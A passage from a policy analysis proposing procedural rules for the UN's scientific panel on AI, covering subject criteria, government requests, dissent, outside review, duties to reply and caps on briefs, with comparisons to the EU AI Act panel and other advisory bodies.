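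The AI Office gives members some say over the panel's ordinary work. At the November meeting, it explained which of its priorities needed scientific input, then invited members to propose topics "for discussion with the AI Office". A week earlier, it had taken a different approach with the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes companies and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented subjects on which it wanted advice and had forum members discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

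### Six rules that could answer the objections

The UN panel has more freedom than the EU panel, and its critics have asked mainly for explanations and safeguards, which six rules could provide. The panel could adopt most of these rules itself, because the General Assembly's resolution includes little detail about how the panel should work.

| Rule | Objection it answers | Where it exists | Who could adopt it for the UN panel |
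|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for choosing subjects | Experts choose without explaining why | IPBES, the biodiversity panel | The panel |
| A request channel beside the own-initiative power | Experts alone set the agenda | Dutch Health Council, EU panel | The panel, informally; the Assembly, as a right |
| Recorded dissent | Apparent agreement hides doubts | International AI Safety Report | The panel |
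| Outside review before release | Hasty briefs raise false alarms | ICES, the marine council | The panel |
| A duty to reply with reasons | Governments can ignore advice without explaining | The Netherlands | The Assembly, or each government for itself |
| A cap on the number of briefs | Briefs crowd out other subjects | No clear example | The panel or the Assembly |

#### Criteria and requests

Criteria for choosing subjects are easy to publish, but they can be too broad to exclude anything. The Dutch Health Council's criterion that a subject be very important would allow almost anything. Strict criteria would exclude too much. If the UN panel required a large body of published research, for example, it could not have written about the Hugging Face break-in two months after the event. It might be better for each brief to name the main subjects the panel passed over and explain why this one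 came first. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson asked why the subject of the first brief came first.

A request channel would address the more basic complaint that governments have no regular way to put questions to the panel. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission and makes policy recommendations, works either on request or on its own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The group can easily do both because it has one main client, whereas the UN panel has 193. At the panel's present rate of two briefs in ten months, governments would choose slightly more than one subject a year if every second brief were reserved for their requests.

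Someone would therefore have to decide which requests to accept. The AI Office does this for the EU panel, but a UN office with the same power could quietly turn away awkward questions. The panel could instead rank requests by published criteria, as IPBES's experts do, and give reasons for those it declines. The panel doesn't need the Assembly's permission to invite suggestions and respond to them like this. Only the Assembly could give governments a right to an answer, and it would have to decide how many of the subjects the panel chooses for itself could be dropped to make room for their requests.

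#### Dissent and outside review

The UN panel lets members state their disagreement at the end of a report. If it doesn't yet allow this in its briefs, doing so would help readers judge how strongly members support a warning. The EU's procedure has no such rule. The regulation doesn't require the EU panel to report its vote, so an alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 could look the same to the AI Office as a unanimous one.

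The drawback is that a government can quote one dissenter to dismiss the view of the other 39 members. It could also press an expert from its own country to dissent. The panel could limit both problems by requiring dissenters to identify the finding they dispute and the evidence against it, and by stating how many members agree with them.

Outside review takes time, which matters most when a panel volunteers a warning about a recent event. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief in September 2026. The climate panel's 16 weeks of review would have delayed it until January 2027. A two-week review by a few outside specialists would have delayed it only until early October, but the brief would still have missed the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", so it was willing to accept less polished text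 to publish sooner.

The panel could publish an urgent brief first, have outsiders review it within a month, and correct it if necessary. This would limit how long an error went uncorrected, though a false alarm could still reach the headlines. Reviewers should include people who think the danger is exaggerated. The company involved should also have a chance to correct factual errors, but no say over the conclusions.

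#### Replies and caps

A duty to reply is the hardest of these rules to transfer to the UN, because no one there can respond on behalf of every government the way a Dutch minister responds to parliament for theirs. The Assembly could ask 193 governments to respond to every brief, but its resolutions generally don't bind them, and small ministries would have to take time from other work to reply. Governments that had to answer every brief would also have a stronger reason to demand control over the panel's subjects.

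The EU's alert is a more practical model because it gives the duty to one office, with a deadline. The Assembly could ask the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue to decide within a month whether to put each brief on the programme, and to publish their reasons. The public would then know who had set a warning aside and why, though no government would have to change its policy. Any government that wanted to go further could promise to reply to its own parliament without waiting for the Assembly.

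A cap on briefs would protect governments' attention and might make the panel choose its subjects more carefully. No major advisory body appears to have a strict one. Even the Dutch Health Council, which volunteers few reports, sets no quota. A cap would also restrict the panel when an unexpected danger appeared. With a limit of one brief in 2026, the panel would have used it in September on the Hugging Face break-in and could not have published its November brief on building AI capacity, a subject that developing countries wanted covered. A panel that saved its only brief for an emergency might publish nothing all year. The UN panel does not yet publish briefs often enough to need a cap.

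### What the Assembly could change in 2027

The Assembly is due to review the panel's mandate at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The present members could then work under a revised mandate for about a year before their terms end.

The review is the main opportunity to create a formal request channel or a duty to reply. Governments could also clear up ambiguities in the drafts by stating that the panel may warn of risks, and whether the "non-prescriptive" rule covers briefs as well as the annual report. If they want conditional recommendations or comparisons of policies, they could authorise the panel to provide them on request. The ozone treaty's technology panel already has a similar arrangement for technical recommendations.

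But reopening the mandate would risk the panel's freedom to choose its briefs, which comes from the words "as it deems necessary". A government that wants a request channel would have to negotiate with others that might want to delete those words. The G77 might accept a request channel in place of that freedom, and governments that fear an embarrassing brief might support the same deal.

The panel could reduce this risk by presenting its criteria, a procedure for suggestions and its rules on dissent and review at the next Global Dialogue in May 2027, before the session opens. Delegates would then have a few months to see how the rules work before deciding whether to impose stricter ones. If the panel waits, critics could argue that it failed to explain how it chooses its subjects despite having more than a year to do so.
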